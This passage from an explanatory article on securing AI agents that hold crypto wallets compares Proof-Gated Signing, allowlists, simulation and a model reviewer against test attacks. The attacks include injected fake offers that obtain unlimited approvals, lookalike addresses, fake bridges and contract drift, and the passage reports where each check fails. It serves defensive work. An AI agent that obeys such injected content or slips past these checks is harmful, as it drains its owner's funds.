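The last two rows differ because of the conditions in the wallet's contract. In 50 scenarios, covering five kinds of attack, the attacker changed something between the check and the transaction. Simulation with policy checks missed all 50. With Proof-Gated Signing, the wallet undid the transaction in 40, and in the other ten the attacker found no profitable move within the conditions.

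Proof-Gated Signing failed in nine scenarios, all involving an exchange that took slightly too much on each of many trades. Every trade lost about 1.8%, within the permitted 3%, so only the session budget limited the damage. The attacker gained between $4,530 and $4,760 in each scenario.

Ghosh designed both the defence and the attacks, so the 93.6% figure can't be used to predict how the system would do against real thieves. The ranking also depends on the mix of attacks. Without the 50 drift scenarios, the allowlist would have prevented all 90 remaining attacks, and Proof-Gated Signing would have prevented 81. The allowlist did so well partly because most of the attacks used unfamiliar contracts. It also refused 20 harmless transactions. Ghosh did not measure how often harmful drift occurs on real networks, which an owner would need to know to judge whether the extra protection is worth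 having.

An independent audit of an early version found that a token's owner could raise its transfer fee after the check, so that the wallet sent the right amount but the payee received only 10% to 70% of it. Ghosh fixed this by having the wallet check what the payee received. Without this added check, all ten such attacks succeeded. The corrected version faced harder attacks than the early one.

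The conditions added a median of about 41,000 gas, roughly twice what a plain ETH transfer uses. With ETH at $2,500, that would cost about 10 cents at a gas price of 1 gwei and $1 at 10 gwei. The guard typically decided in less than a fifth of a second. Refusing harmless transactions may be the bigger drawback. In a separate trial of 200 random harmless transactions over five sessions, 183 passed, and the session budget blocked nine of the other 17 because it also counts ordinary trading fees.

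### All the automated checks stopped the malicious approvals

Two kinds of scenario involved an unlimited approval to an untrusted spender. In one, the attacker obtained the approval through a fake offer of free tokens and used it immediately. In the other, the attacker took the tokens after the agent had finished. Proof-Gated Signing refused all 20 scenarios.

Ghosh doesn't report separate approval results for the other defences, but the published counts are enough to work them out:

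- The allowlist missed 40 attacks, and all of them were drift attacks on contracts it trusted. It therefore stopped all 20 approval scenarios.
- Simulation with policy checks missed 59 attacks. Of these, 50 were drift attacks and nine were the slow drain through bad trades, so it also stopped all 20.
- A model acting as reviewer saw 60 attacks and stopped 35. Ghosh gives its scores for eight of the 12 kinds of attack, and these account for 15. The other four kinds contain exactly 20 scenarios, so the reviewer must have stopped every one, including all ten approval scenarios in its sample.

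These were easy cases because every one combined an unlimited amount with a spender that the owner had not listed. The 20 scenarios were also just two scripts with ten sets of amounts. No harmful script asked for a modest allowance, which a reviewer might find less suspicious, or used a spender that the owner already trusted.

The simulation succeeded because it read allowances as well as balances and checked the spenders against a list. For this type of attack, the solver and the conditions in the wallet's contract added no protection beyond that of a correct list of spenders. An owner mainly worried about injected approvals can get most of the tested protection from that list alone.

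### A second model as reviewer

The reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5, received the user's task and a readable version of each transaction, with known addresses labelled, and decided whether to allow each one. It stopped every malicious approval, but only three of five invoice payments to an attacker and three of five payments to an address resembling the right one. A likely reason is that a payment to the wrong address looks much like a payment to the right one, whereas an unlimited approval for an unlabelled address is unusual in itself.

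The reviewer allowed all five deposits into a fake bridge, which look just like deposits into a real one. It objected to all five trades that accepted any price, however bad, before an attacker had done anything. The simulation could not detect that risk. The reviewer also refused five harmless trades with the same setting, which was reasonable.

The reviewer's total stayed at 35 when it was given the simulation's results. It caught all five trades on a fake exchange, up from one, and approved more of the harmless transactions. But it allowed all five attacks on an upgradeable exchange, three of which it had stopped without the simulation. The simulation ran before the attacker replaced the exchange's code, so its results looked reassuring. These differences are suggestive at best, because the test used one model and only five cases of each kind.

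Ghosh's reviewer did not receive the invoices and web pages that an agent reads. Giving it these might help it spot a wrong address, but would also expose it to the same injected text as the agent. It is better to let a reviewer refuse transactions that the fixed rules allow than to let it approve transactions that the rules refuse.

### Permits and trusted contracts that change later

None of these results covers permits, which give the guard no transaction to simulate. Ghosh lists such signatures as outside the system's guarantee.

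Wallet makers have begun to offer rules for signed messages, but owners have to write them carefully. A sample rule in Coinbase's documentation restricts signatures to messages meant for the USDC contract on Base. It would still allow a permit giving an attacker unlimited USDC, because that permit is meant for the same contract. Coinbase also offers a rule that can restrict the spender and the amount by checking individual fields. Cobo has no spending caps for signed messages, but its rules can check the same fields, send large amounts to the owner for review and limit the number of requests. By default, Cobo refuses any message that no policy covers.

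A trusted spender can also become dangerous after the check. In one of Ghosh's harmless scenarios, the agent granted an unlimited approval to a trusted exchange and then traded. Proof-Gated Signing, the allowlist and the reviewer passed every such case they were given, which was correct within the test because nobody abused the allowance. But if an attacker later found a flaw in that exchange or replaced its code, none of these checks would stop the theft, because even the wallet's contract enforces its conditions only when the wallet itself carries out a transaction.

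The remedy is to apply the rule about leftover allowances to trusted spenders too. If the agent approves the exact amount, trades, and ends with an allowance of zero in the same transaction, later changes to the exchange's code don't matter.

Some wallet contracts already enforce simpler conditions on the blockchain, where an attacker can't avoid them by bypassing the company's servers. MetaMask's *Use spending limit scopes* gives the example of a permission to transfer 10 USDC a day. Base documents a permission with a spending limit for each period and an end date. Cobo's smart-contract wallets can restrict approvals to listed spenders and a maximum amount.

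### A policy for a small wallet

Suppose the company in the earlier examples opens a separate wallet for its invoice agent. The wallet has no existing allowances and follows these rules:

- **Balance:** The wallet holds 1,000 USDC and 0.004 ETH for fees, worth $10 if ETH costs $2,500. Customers pay into a different account that the agent can't use, and only a person can add money.
- **Daily limit:** No more than 100 USDC may leave in any 24 hours. Transfers and approvals both count in full, and a trade counts once, when the agent approves it.
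- **Recipients:** The agent may pay three suppliers, whose addresses a person has entered. It may not send ETH to anyone.
- **Spenders:** The agent may approve one exchange, where it buys ETH for fees. USDC is the only token it may approve.
- **Exact approvals:** The approval and the trade run in one transaction, which fails if any allowance is left over.
- **Signatures:** The wallet refuses permits, Permit2 messages and account delegations.

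Circle's limits and recipient rules can express much of this for USDC, but they use the same list for recipients and spenders. Coinbase's and Cobo's rules can check an approval's spender and amount. The rule against leftover allowances needs a wallet contract like the one Ghosh built.

To find the worst case, assume that an attacker controls everything the agent proposes. The list of recipients should keep the attacker from being paid directly. But the attacker could still have the agent overpay a supplier or trade at a terrible price, so the calculation treats all the money that leaves as lost:

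maximum USDC loss = min(balance + deposits, old allowances + daily limit × number of limit periods)

A person reviews the wallet's transactions every morning, never more than 30 hours apart. In 30 hours, the agent could use the full limit twice, once just after a review and again 24 hours later. The attacker could therefore take up to min(1,000 + 0, 0 + 100 × 2) = 200 USDC and waste the $10 of ETH on fees, for a total loss of $210.

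If the daily limit ignored approvals and the wallet had no list of spenders, one unlimited approval would expose all 1,000 USDC at once.

Longer gaps between reviews raise the loss. Over ten days, the agent could use the limit 11 times, which is enough to empty the wallet. Adding a limit of 300 USDC in any 30 days would cap the loss at $310, including fees, but the company's legitimate payments would also have to fit within that limit.

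The $210 figure holds only if the checks work. If a thief stole the signing key, or a flaw in the guard let an unlimited approval through, the loss could reach the whole $1,010 balance. Only the rules that keep customers' payments and the company's other savings out of this wallet would still help.
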